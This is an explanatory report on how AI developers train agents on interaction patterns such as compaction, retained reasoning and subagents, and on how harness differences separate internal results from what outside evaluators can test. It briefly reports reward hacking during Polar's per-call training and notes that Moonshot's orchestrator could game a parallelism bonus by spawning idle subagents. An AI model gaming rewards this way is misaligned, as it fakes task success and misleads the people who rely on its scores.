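# Training AI agents on new ways of using tools before release: the gap between internal and public models, and what outside evaluators can see

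## What do model, tool, harness and release mean here?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now use these models to build agents, which search the web, edit files and run programs over many steps with little human help. The developers train the models to work with tools in particular ways, often before anyone outside the company can use the model or the features it was trained with. The test scores and safety reports that outsiders read may therefore describe a different system from the one the developer uses internally.

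A model alone cannot look up current information or act on a computer. Lambert illustrates both limits in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture from his course on how developers refine models after their first training. A model asked who is president today can rely only on training data that stops at some past date. It cannot sort the research papers in a downloads folder, because that requires changing something on a computer. A tool is an action that the model can request, such as a web search, a command or a file edit. The harness is the software around the model that gives it its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Lambert's formula for a language model today is "model weights + tools + harness".

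People in the field don't fully agree on what "harness" means. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) was prompted by a conference where one of the company's staff heard many conflicting explanations of "harness" and "scaffold". In the narrow usage, scaffolding covers the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and the harness is only the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. In the broad usage, the harness is everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for comparing what insiders and outsiders have, because someone who gets only the weights lacks both the scaffolding and the loop.

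Testers also use "harness" in another sense. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the attempts and grades them. It also points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the agent harness together, which is easy to forget when reading a leaderboard.

### One coding agent, five steps

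Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, follows the agent through a small request to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see on this call. It contains general instructions, a list of tools with the form each request must take, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder, and finally the user's request.
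2. The model produces private reasoning, text in which it works towards its next action. Codex receives a short summary of this and an encrypted copy that OpenAI's servers can decode.
3. The model produces a tool call, here a structured request to run a command that prints the README. Nothing has happened on the machine yet.
4. The harness runs the command and captures the output.
5. The harness adds the reasoning, the request and the output to the end of the old context and sends the whole, now longer, back to the model.

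The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. Everything from the user's request to that message is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

The weights produce the reasoning, the tool call, and the decisions to read the file before editing it and to stop. But the model only outputs tokens, the small units of text that it reads and writes. The harness does everything else, including passing the contents of the README to the model. If it passed on only the first ten lines, the same weights would have less information and would probably produce a worse diagram.

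Settings are options that a user or tester can change without altering the weights or rewriting the harness. One is reasoning effort, which OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes as the amount of thinking a model uses on a problem. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. The GPT-5.6 card plots performance at several effort levels because no single score would describe the model. Other settings control which folders the agent may access, or how long the history may grow before the harness shortens it.

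In practice, the harness and its settings are hard to separate, and users can't control some parts of the harness. Codex sends requests to the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that outside programs use to reach the company's servers. According to Bolin, the server writes the opening system message and sets the order of the first items in the prompt. An outside developer who builds a harness on that API therefore still depends on part of OpenAI's harness.

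### Reinforcement learning and interaction patterns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task, so nobody has to write out the correct steps in advance. A developer builds an RL environment, which consists of a task, its tools and a rule for scoring attempts. For example, the task might be to repair a faulty program, and the rule might be that the program's tests must pass. The model tries the task many times inside a harness, and each complete attempt, recorded step by step, is called a rollout. The score may come from an automatic check or from a human or machine judge, either once at the end or after every step. A program called the trainer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, making the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely, and the next batch of attempts starts from the adjusted weights.

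The harness is part of what the model learns from. Hugging Face points out that a mistake in what the model sees during use is easy to fix by changing the text, but fixing the same mistake in training means training the model again. A model that could always see its earlier reasoning during training has had little chance to learn to work without it.

An interaction pattern is a fixed way for a model to work with tools, memory and other agents over many steps. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later steps instead of deleting it after each one. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter state, usually a summary, so the model can keep working. A subagent is an agent that another agent calls to handle part of a job. It reasons separately and returns a result. Tool calls written as code let the model write one program that calls several tools and returns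 only the final output.

Each of these names covers a range of practice. For example, "retained reasoning" on a specification sheet doesn't specify how long the model retains its reasoning. According to Lambert, most systems keep reasoning between the tool calls of one turn and erase it when the next turn begins, which makes the model cheaper to serve; Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, also keeps it across turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setting for GPT-5.6 that likewise keeps reasoning across both tool calls and turns.

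Compaction exists because of the context window, the limit on how many tokens a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Every step of the README job lengthened the history, and a long job would overflow the window. At first, Codex users had to type a command that made the model write a summary, which then replaced the history. OpenAI later built compaction into its API. Bolin writes that Codex now requests it automatically once the history passes a set length, and the server returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. This is more convenient but harder for an outsider to inspect, because users can't read the encrypted item as they could the summary.

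Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) illustrates tool calls written as code with the question of which members of a team of twenty overspent their travel budget last quarter. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests each person's expenses, receives some 2,000 lines in its context, and must write out the sums and the comparisons with the budget limits itself. With code, the model writes a short Python program that fetches the records, does the sums and prints the names of those who overspent, so only two or three names enter its context. The tools and data are the same, but the two methods require different skills, and the second works only if the harness can run the program.

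Subagents can also be a setting. OpenAI offers a setting called "ultra" for GPT-5.6, which coordinates several agents working in parallel on one task. Choosing it changes the number of agents but not the model's weights.

### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the developer ever releases it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, define it by who has access: the system is available to the developing organisation and to nobody else. They also quote the International AI Safety Report, which notes that external deployment may be public or may reach only private customers. That makes four stages in all:

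- training, in which the weights are still changing and researchers test successive checkpoints;
- internal deployment, in which staff and company systems put a checkpoint to work;
- limited release, in which chosen customers or testers get access;
- general release, in which the developer opens the model to the public.

A model need not pass through all four stages. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of the most advanced systems to stay inside the company, possibly for as long as they are in service. The system can also differ between stages, because an internal version of a model may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get. Even after release, one name can cover more than one set of weights. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 card that it keeps revising its models, and that figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ a little from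 those in older cards.

Features have their own release dates. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic released three features to outside developers in beta, including one that lets the model write tool calls as code and a tool search that loads tool descriptions only when the model needs them. Anthropic had already tested the tool search on Opus 4.5 and the older Opus 4, and its spreadsheet product, Claude for Excel, already relied on tool calls written as code. The tool that runs this code also has versions. Its label ends with the date 25 August 2025 in the November announcement and 20 January 2026 in later Anthropic documentation.

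A model can be on sale before a feature that improves its work. A developer could also train a model on a new form of compaction, release the model, and make that form of compaction available to outside programmers months later or not at all. Release dates alone can't show whether a model was trained on a feature, because a model may work with a feature it wasn't trained on.

### Two gaps

A developer can see different results from everyone else for two reasons. The first is that the developer has unreleased weights that are more capable than any it offers. Outsiders can't access these weights by changing the settings or harness. The second is that the weights are available, but a tester or customer runs them under conditions they weren't trained for.

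The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing, is a clear example of a model being tested under different conditions from those it was trained in. Its official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI states that it trains its models, and runs them in its own products, with reasoning retained and long histories summarised (compaction). When its staff turned both settings on, the same model scored far higher. OpenAI had an obvious interest in explaining away a poor result, but the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, later found a large difference as well. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one run of GPT-6 Astra under a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep with one run under a harness that preserves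 its reasoning and uses compaction.

A mismatch can be deliberate, as when a tester wants identical conditions for every company's model and accepts that some will do worse as a result. It can also be forced, if the developer has not opened the feature to outsiders, or accidental, if nobody told the tester that the setting mattered. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, can fix accidental mismatches and some forced ones, but it can't give the tester a checkpoint that the developer has withheld.

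The internal-public gap is the difference, at a given date, between what a developer can do with its best system and what outsiders can do with the systems available to them. Unreleased weights, unreleased features and looser internal permissions all widen it. When outsiders fail to reproduce a result, the reason is therefore unclear, since the developer may have used a better model or the same model in a better harness.

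To tell these apart, an outside evaluator needs to know which checkpoint it has and how the developer runs it. An embedded assessor, who works inside a developer with agreed access to internal models and records, is in the best position to ask. Evaluators who stay outside depend on what the developer gives them. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, received access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and separately a guide to setting up the Codex harness. With only the checkpoint, METR would have had the right weights but would have had to guess at the set-up in which OpenAI uses them.

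## How does a lab train a model on a new way of using tools?

To train a model on an interaction pattern, a developer builds the pattern into the harness and the tasks and then runs reinforcement learning on them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they do this. Three Chinese companies that release their models' weights, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot, have published a good deal more, and so have academic groups. The work goes roughly in this order:

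1. Engineers design the pattern. They settle what the model will see at each step and which actions it can take, for instance that it must write a summary whenever its context is nearly full.
2. They build RL environments that call for the pattern. A task that fits comfortably in one context window can't teach compaction.
3. They collect rollouts from the current checkpoint, score them and update the weights.
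4. They test the new checkpoint on tasks that they kept out of training.
5. They return to step 3 with the new weights, or to step 1 if the pattern itself worked badly.

Building the environments is a large part of the job. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's report on its own models, describes how the company builds environments from pull requests, the proposed code changes that programmers submit on GitHub. A pull request usually includes a description of the problem, the changed code and some tests. An agent builds a container in which the old version of the project runs. For a bug fix, the reward depends on whether the model's code passes the tests that failed before the human programmer's fix and still passes those that already worked. MiniMax first checks that the human fix meets this standard. It then creates more tasks from the same pull requests by adding bugs, or by having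 the model write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

Many useful tasks have no such tests. When the model builds a whole application, MiniMax has a second agent start the program, click its buttons, fill in its forms and judge the layout. The company uses these judgments to choose which attempts to keep as training examples. If an application won't start, the company rejects it without further checks.

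Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces now and then. MiniMax therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate selected examples that alternate reasoning with tool calls. The rollouts that follow are hard to schedule because one may take seconds and another hours. Training on whichever rollouts finish first fills the early batches with short, easy tasks, while keeping to strict order leaves machines idle behind one slow job. MiniMax lets the trainer take finished rollouts in any order, but only from about the first 30 per cent of the queue.

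### Why the result fits the harness

Write Hₜ for the full history of a rollout up to step t: the request, everything the model has written and every tool result. The model doesn't see Hₜ. It sees the context that the harness h makes out of it:

cₜ = h(Hₜ)

The model then produces an action aₜ, which is all the text of one call, including any reasoning, tool request or summary. In reinforcement learning the model is called the policy, and π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces aₜ in context cₜ. The harness carries out the action, obtains a result oₜ and adds both to the history. At the end, the whole rollout τ receives a reward R(τ). Training searches for weights that make the expected reward as large as possible:

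J(θ; h) = E[R(τ)], where τ comes from running π_θ inside h

The trainer improves J by small steps in the direction

E[Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | h(Hₜ))]

Here ∇ log π_θ is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and Aₜ, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt went than expected. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

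The formula depends on the harness h, because its sum includes only contexts that h produces. If h always keeps the model's reasoning, no term in the sum rewards the model for working without it. A tester who swaps in another harness h′ is measuring J(θ; h′), which the trainer never optimised. The model may still score well, because the weights are the same and much of what it learned about programming will carry over, but only a test can show how much.

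MiniMax draws the same boundary, treating everything outside the model's output as part of the environment, including the code that trims the context and the code that starts subagents. The model doesn't need any indication of whether its context is a plain record or a complete rewrite.

A developer can reduce a model's dependence on one harness by training it across many, which replaces J(θ; h) with its average over those harnesses. MiniMax writes that its training system has worked with hundreds of agent scaffolds, and it varies the scaffold when it collects office and search examples so that the model doesn't depend on one layout of tools. The model is then fitted to a range of harnesses, which is better for outsiders if their own resembles one of them.

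### One update by hand

Suppose the model makes four attempts at repairing the same faulty program, and the tests give them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages:

(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for the two successes

(0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for the two failures

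This way of scoring attempts against each other is the core of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a widely used training method. *ReSum* (2026) uses a variant that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal.

A simplified model with one weight, z, shows how training changes behaviour. The model either runs the tests first, with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or starts editing at once. Initially z = 0, so p = 0.5. In this example, both successful attempts ran the tests first and both failures didn't. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.5 for running the tests and −p = −0.5 for editing at once. Multiplying these by the advantages, +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, gives +0.5 for all four attempts, so they all make testing first more likely. With a step size of 0.2 applied to their average, z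 moves from 0 to 0.1 and p rises from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. Hundreds of such updates can lead the model to run the tests first most of the time.

This arithmetic doesn't show that running the tests caused the success. If both successful attempts also happened to open with a long plan, the update strengthens long plans just as much. Such coincidences cancel out only over many attempts and tasks. When all attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is one reason to discard tasks that are too easy, as MiniMax does with its terminal exercises.

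A rollout also contains much text that the model didn't write, such as instructions, file contents and test output. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a mask, which is 1 for tokens the model produced and 0 for the rest. If the model writes a 40-token command and gets back 3,000 tokens of test output, only the 40 command tokens contribute to the update. The output still matters because the model's next action depends on it. Without the mask, a successful rollout would also train the model to write test output itself, which a coding agent shouldn't do.

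MiniMax's rollouts can run to 192,000 tokens and thousands of actions, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which actions helped. So the company adds smaller rewards and penalties along the way, such as a penalty for a malformed tool call. Assigning credit is even harder when the model can rewrite its own history or hand work to other agents.

### Compaction: the summary is an action too

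When a model summarises its history, the summary is one of its actions, and the harness builds every later context from it. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on its summaries along with the rest of its work. The researchers are at Tsinghua University, and three were interns at Z.ai during the project. They report that the method was used in training Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2.

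In this set-up, the context holds 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on the model's size. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the harness prompts the model for a summary of the goal, the actions so far, unresolved errors and likely next steps. It then deletes the history except for the system instructions and normally the last two steps, and the model continues from its summary. This can happen up to three times in a rollout.

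Before training anything, Li and colleagues tested how much the summary affects an agent's performance. They kept one small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the agent and had different models write its summaries. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent. With its own summaries, it scored 50.5 per cent. Even a capable agent can fail if a summary omits a file path or an error message.

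The training gives the summary the same final reward as everything else in the rollout. If the summary left out a file path and the repair then failed, the update makes that summary less likely. Li and colleagues don't grade the summary separately, because a hand-made measure of quality may miss details that later steps need. *FoldAct* (2025), by contrast, adds a reward for summaries that keep the necessary information and don't invent any. Without it, summaries that make up a tenth of the model's tokens would receive only about a tenth of the training signal, although everything afterwards depends on them.

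There is decent evidence that the shared reward teaches the model something about summarising. Li and colleagues trained a version with compaction but masked the summary tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, masking lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score by 1.5 points and the larger GLM-4.5-Air's by 1.9, which is within the noise or close to it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the scores were 7.8 and 4.5 points lower. In the larger model's training, summaries grew longer and more detailed when their tokens were included and shrank when they were masked. These results don't show whether a separate reward would work better still.

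Compaction also breaks a rollout into pieces, each with its own context. If the trainer averages over pieces, a rollout with many summaries counts for more than one with few, even when both earned the same reward. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes the same bias in existing training software. Li and colleagues average over tokens instead. Without this correction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.0 per cent, about the same as before training, rather than 66.4.

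A subtler error arises if the trainer places the final reward at the end of every piece, because early work then looks as though it came just before the success. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the advantage of an earlier piece by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of trainable tokens that came after it and γλ, a number at or just below 1, sets how fast credit fades. With γλ = 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, the piece keeps about 37 per cent of its advantage. They call this an approximation. The exact calculation would have forced the trainer to process the pieces one after another.

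The group of four from the worked example fits this setting badly, because the trainer has to wait for the slowest attempt, and an attempt with three summaries can be very slow. Li and colleagues instead use one attempt per task and a critic, a second model that learns to predict the eventual reward from the current context. The advantage then reflects how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted. Their method scored 4.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than their own version of SUPO, an earlier method that also trains the summaries but gives every piece of a rollout the same group-based advantage. *ReSum* (2025), which shares only its name with the 2026 method, also spreads one advantage over all pieces. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes another design, ECHO, in which the model selects past turns to keep instead of writing a summary, and the turns it selected in successful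 rollouts get the credit. Researchers haven't yet agreed on how to do this, so two models that both "support compaction" may have learned different skills.

The same experiments also show what happens when training and use don't match. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without compaction, raised GLM-4.7-Flash from 47.3 to 52.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in a single window. When Li and colleagues switched compaction on only for the test, the trained model fell to 48.2, below the untrained model's 50.5 under the same condition. But switching compaction on for the test raised the larger model's score from 58.3 to 62.5. An unfamiliar pattern can evidently still help if it gives the model room that it badly needs.

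They also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a window of 160,000 tokens and tested both versions both ways:

| SWE-bench Verified, per cent | Tested with compaction | Tested in one 160,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| Trained in one long window | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Trained with compaction | 66.4 | 61.8 |

Each trained version did best under the conditions it was trained in, as expected from the formula. But on Terminal-Bench, the model trained with compaction did better under both conditions. The SWE-bench figures come from 200 sampled tasks and three test runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.8 points, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that the gains don't consistently carry over to single-window use.

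### Subagents: who earned the reward?

Suppose a main agent, or orchestrator, sends five helpers to research a question, and the final answer is wrong. One helper may have misread a source, or all five may have done well and the orchestrator asked them the wrong questions or combined their work badly. Training that gives every agent the same negative advantage will discourage a lot of good work.

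*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi team, introduces Agent Swarm, a system that deals with the problem by training only one side. According to Kimi's launch post, a trainable orchestrator divides the task and hands the parts to frozen subagents, whose weights stay fixed during this training. In the terms used above, the subagents are part of h. Their answers arrive like tool results, and only the orchestrator's own tokens count in the update.

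Freezing the helpers makes it much clearer which actions deserve credit for a result, but it also keeps the helpers from getting better at their role. The orchestrator also learns how much to rely on these particular helpers and how much to explain to them, so replacing them with a stronger or weaker model changes the conditions the orchestrator was trained for.

An orchestrator can also fail by never delegating, since doing everything itself is a safe default. Moonshot's reward therefore includes a bonus for running subagents in parallel. The orchestrator can collect this bonus by launching subagents with nothing useful to do, so a second term rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. A third term rewards the quality of the final result.

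Moonshot measures the length of the work in "critical steps", which count the steps in the longest chain of work instead of the total across all agents. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three helpers that need 10, 6 and 4 steps, the total is 21 but the critical length is 11. Splitting the 10-step job between two helpers would shorten the critical length, but adding a fourth helper with a pointless 3-step task would not. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, says the measure is useful because it separates real parallel progress from padding.

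MiniMax uses a simpler method to encourage parallel work: it rewards a rollout for finishing quickly in clock time, compared with a reference time. This reward favours any kind of parallel work, including several tool calls at once, and doesn't require counting helpers. It doesn't address which helper deserved the credit.

Moonshot says Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The survey calls it the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator, but finds too little detail about the data and optimiser for anyone to reproduce it. For OpenAI's Codex, the survey found product material about agents working in parallel, but does not claim there is a public training objective behind it. Outsiders can therefore buy a multi-agent setting such as GPT-5.6's "ultra" without learning whether OpenAI trained the model to direct other agents or only gave it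 a way to do so.

### Retained reasoning: later steps lean on earlier notes

Split each action into private reasoning rₜ and a visible tool call uₜ. A harness that retains reasoning builds the next context from everything:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, rₜ, uₜ, oₜ)

A harness that deletes it leaves a gap:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, uₜ, oₜ)

Suppose that at step 3 of a repair the model reasons that the date parser fails only in leap years and that the fault is probably in a helper file, which it opens at step 9. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the model can use it at step 9, and a successful repair reinforces both the reasoning and its later use. If the harness deletes the reasoning, the model has to work the point out again, and the reasoning at step 3 gets credit only for the tool call that immediately followed it. Training with deletion therefore favours models that record important findings where they will survive,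 in a visible message or a file. Training that keeps the reasoning doesn't encourage this, so the model's findings exist only in its reasoning and are lost if a tester deletes that reasoning.

MiniMax trains with retained reasoning and reports that removing it lowered scores across its agent benchmarks, most of all in long searches and software work. The company gives no figures for this comparison. It also removed the reasoning from a model trained to have it, so the drop reflects both the value of the reasoning and the model's unfamiliarity with working without it. Separating the two effects would take a second model trained without retention from the start. MiniMax doesn't always use full retention itself. In its own web-search tests, the harness drops all the model's replies and all tool results once they fill 30 per cent of the maximum context.

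*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a smaller effect. It compares Qwen models, an open family from Alibaba, with and without their earlier reasoning on multi-turn tool-calling tasks. Keeping the earlier reasoning improved the performance of reasoning models by about 2 to 5 per cent. OpenAI found a far larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, where a game runs over many moves and losing earlier reasoning should do more harm.

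### Training through a finished harness

To train a model through a harness, the trainer has to run that harness, which used to mean rewriting the agent's loop inside the training software. The rewritten loop may differ from the product in small ways, and the model then learns to work with the copy instead of the product. Some harnesses can't be rewritten this way because their makers distribute them as closed programs. *Agent Lightning v1.0* uses the term "harnessed agentic RL" for training through the same harness that the agent will use after deployment.

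Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, do this without opening the harness. Agents differ greatly on the inside, but each of them has to send requests to a model, and Polar intercepts those requests:

1. The user changes a setting in the harness so that its requests go to Polar's proxy, a program that stands between the harness and the model.
2. The proxy recognises whether the request follows Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's format and translates it for the open model under training.
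3. The model answers, and the proxy stores the exact tokens and their probabilities.
4. The proxy translates the answer back into the format that the harness expects, and the harness carries on as usual.

Storing exact tokens matters because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. A trainer that worked from a written transcript could reward tokens the model never produced. After the run, the benchmark's tests score the repaired code, and Polar joins the recorded calls into training sequences. Calls stay in the same sequence as long as each context only adds to the previous one, while a compaction or a new subagent starts a new one.

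In one comparison over three training steps, joining the calls cut the number of separate updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2. Xu and colleagues also tried treating every call as a separate sample with the final reward attached, and saw "significant reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without doing the task properly. They attributed this to poorly assigned credit, a problem that compaction and subagents also cause.

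In the main experiment, the researchers trained a separate copy of one small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, in each of four coding harnesses. They used GRPO to train each copy for one pass through 293 tasks, with 16 attempts per task. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

| Harness | Before training, per cent | After training, per cent | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
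| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |

All four rows start from the same weights, yet before training the model solved about a third of the problems in Qwen Code and Pi and almost none in Codex. It clearly had some ability to repair software but couldn't apply it through Codex, whose tool formats, context handling and way of submitting a fix were unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues also explain the 22.6-point gain this way. Even after training, the Codex copy scored lower than the untrained model did in Pi, so most of its gain looks like recovered ability rather than new skill. The smallest gain, 0.6 points in Qwen Code, amounts to three problems on a benchmark of 500.

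Xu and colleagues report no score for a model trained in one harness and tested in another. The table shows that training inside a harness can teach a model to use it, but not how much the copy trained in Codex would gain or lose in Claude Code. The model is also very small, and a larger one may adapt to an unfamiliar harness with much less help.

Polar lets anyone with enough computing power train an open-weight model to work with a commercial harness. Outsiders still can't train a closed model to work with their own harness, because that requires changing weights that the developer keeps private.

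### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own training

Anthropic describes this training most clearly in a job advertisement posted on 1 August 2025, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Tool Use*, for people to "design and implement novel reinforcement learning environments and methodologies" for tool use. The team works on the accuracy of tool calls, long workflows, large and changing sets of tools, and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool results. It supports other teams that build coding, search, memory and multi-agent products, and recruits are expected to carry their research into "production models". Anthropic has also advertised for an engineer to build environments that train Claude as a "virtual collaborator", on tasks from navigating a company's internal knowledge to building financial models.

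Job advertisements are decent evidence of what a company intends to do, and these show fairly clearly that research on new environments comes first and a released model later. They don't link any environment to a specific model. They also don't show which Claude model trained with retained reasoning or on tool calls written as code, how Anthropic scored the attempts, or how long before release the training took place.

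OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (19 November 2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through a process called compaction". The training also included tasks meant to make the model a better collaborator in the Codex CLI. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, dated a day earlier, has almost the same sentence about compaction. OpenAI therefore trained the model on compaction before releasing it, and did some of the training with its own harness in mind. It recommended the model only for coding work "in Codex or Codex-like environments", which makes sense for a model trained partly for that harness. On launch day, subscribers could use the model in Codex, but developers had to wait for API access.

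The announcement leaves out nearly everything that Li and colleagues had to decide. It doesn't describe the reward, the algorithm or the environments. It also doesn't state whether the model was trained to write the summaries or only to work from them, how many compactions a training rollout contained, or when the training began. The published scores don't isolate the effect of compaction. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 77.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified against 73.7 for its predecessor, but OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning effort and with compaction on in every test, and published no score with compaction off.

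## How much do scores depend on the interaction pattern a model was trained with?

OpenAI compared a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without compaction and retained reasoning. It published the results in July 2026, after Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, with an official score of 7.8 per cent. GPT-5.5, an older model, had scored only 0.43 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from those two models. That analysis prompted OpenAI's staff to read some of Sol's attempts, and OpenAI's staff concluded that much of Sol's confusion came from the harness.

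ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number a person needs, so a model can finish a game and still lose points for taking more actions. ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level at the median among the people who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its earlier reasoning

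The official harness showed Sol each frame of the game as text. The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, but Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them. Any discovery Sol didn't write down was lost by the next move, and the notes lasted only until the harness dropped that part of the history.

OpenAI ran the same model through its Responses API, retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping messages. It set the context limit at 175,000 tokens, which is close to the official limit of 175,000 characters because most of the text is game grids, where each character takes about one token. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and its output tokens fell to about a sixth. OpenAI's staff noticed that the model thought for less time before each move, since it no longer had to interpret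 the game from scratch, and kept to a coherent strategy for longer. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The second arrangement matches how OpenAI trains its models. The company had seen the problem before, when a generic harness dropped the model's reasoning and caused surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark.

The size of the difference is uncertain. OpenAI describes gains from both settings, but its text gives a score only for the two together. The games OpenAI used are also public, whereas ARC Prize ranks models on a separate Semi-Private set. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder, so a model should score higher on the Semi-Private set. But under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and only 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard. ARC Prize counts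 a single run, so chance may partly explain this result.

The different task sets also make it hard to rank Sol against its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent scored by Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's model from the same month. Opus 5 got its score with the official harness and on the leaderboard's games, so the two results differ in test conditions as well as in model. In the same article, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the use of general-purpose settings that every API user can switch on, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

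### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

ARC Prize ran its own comparison in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's context features. For Astra, these are compaction and retained reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read. The table gives the scores on the Semi-Private set and the cost of each run.

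| Reasoning effort | Standard, per cent | Standard, cost | Adapter, per cent | Adapter, cost | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 | 61.5 |

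The best score under the Adapter is 37.2 points above the best under the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with effort set to none in the Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

The Adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort, costing about a third less at maximum effort and less than half as much at none. ARC Prize compared the two harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both, public games included. The Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49 per cent fewer tokens. This comparison leaves out the combinations that Astra solved under only one harness, where the choice of harness mattered most.

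Retained reasoning can't easily explain the bottom row of the table. If an effort setting of "none" means that Astra writes no private reasoning, the Adapter had no such reasoning to preserve. The 61.5-point difference would then have to come from compaction or another difference between the two harnesses. ARC Prize tested the features together, so its results can't separate their effects.

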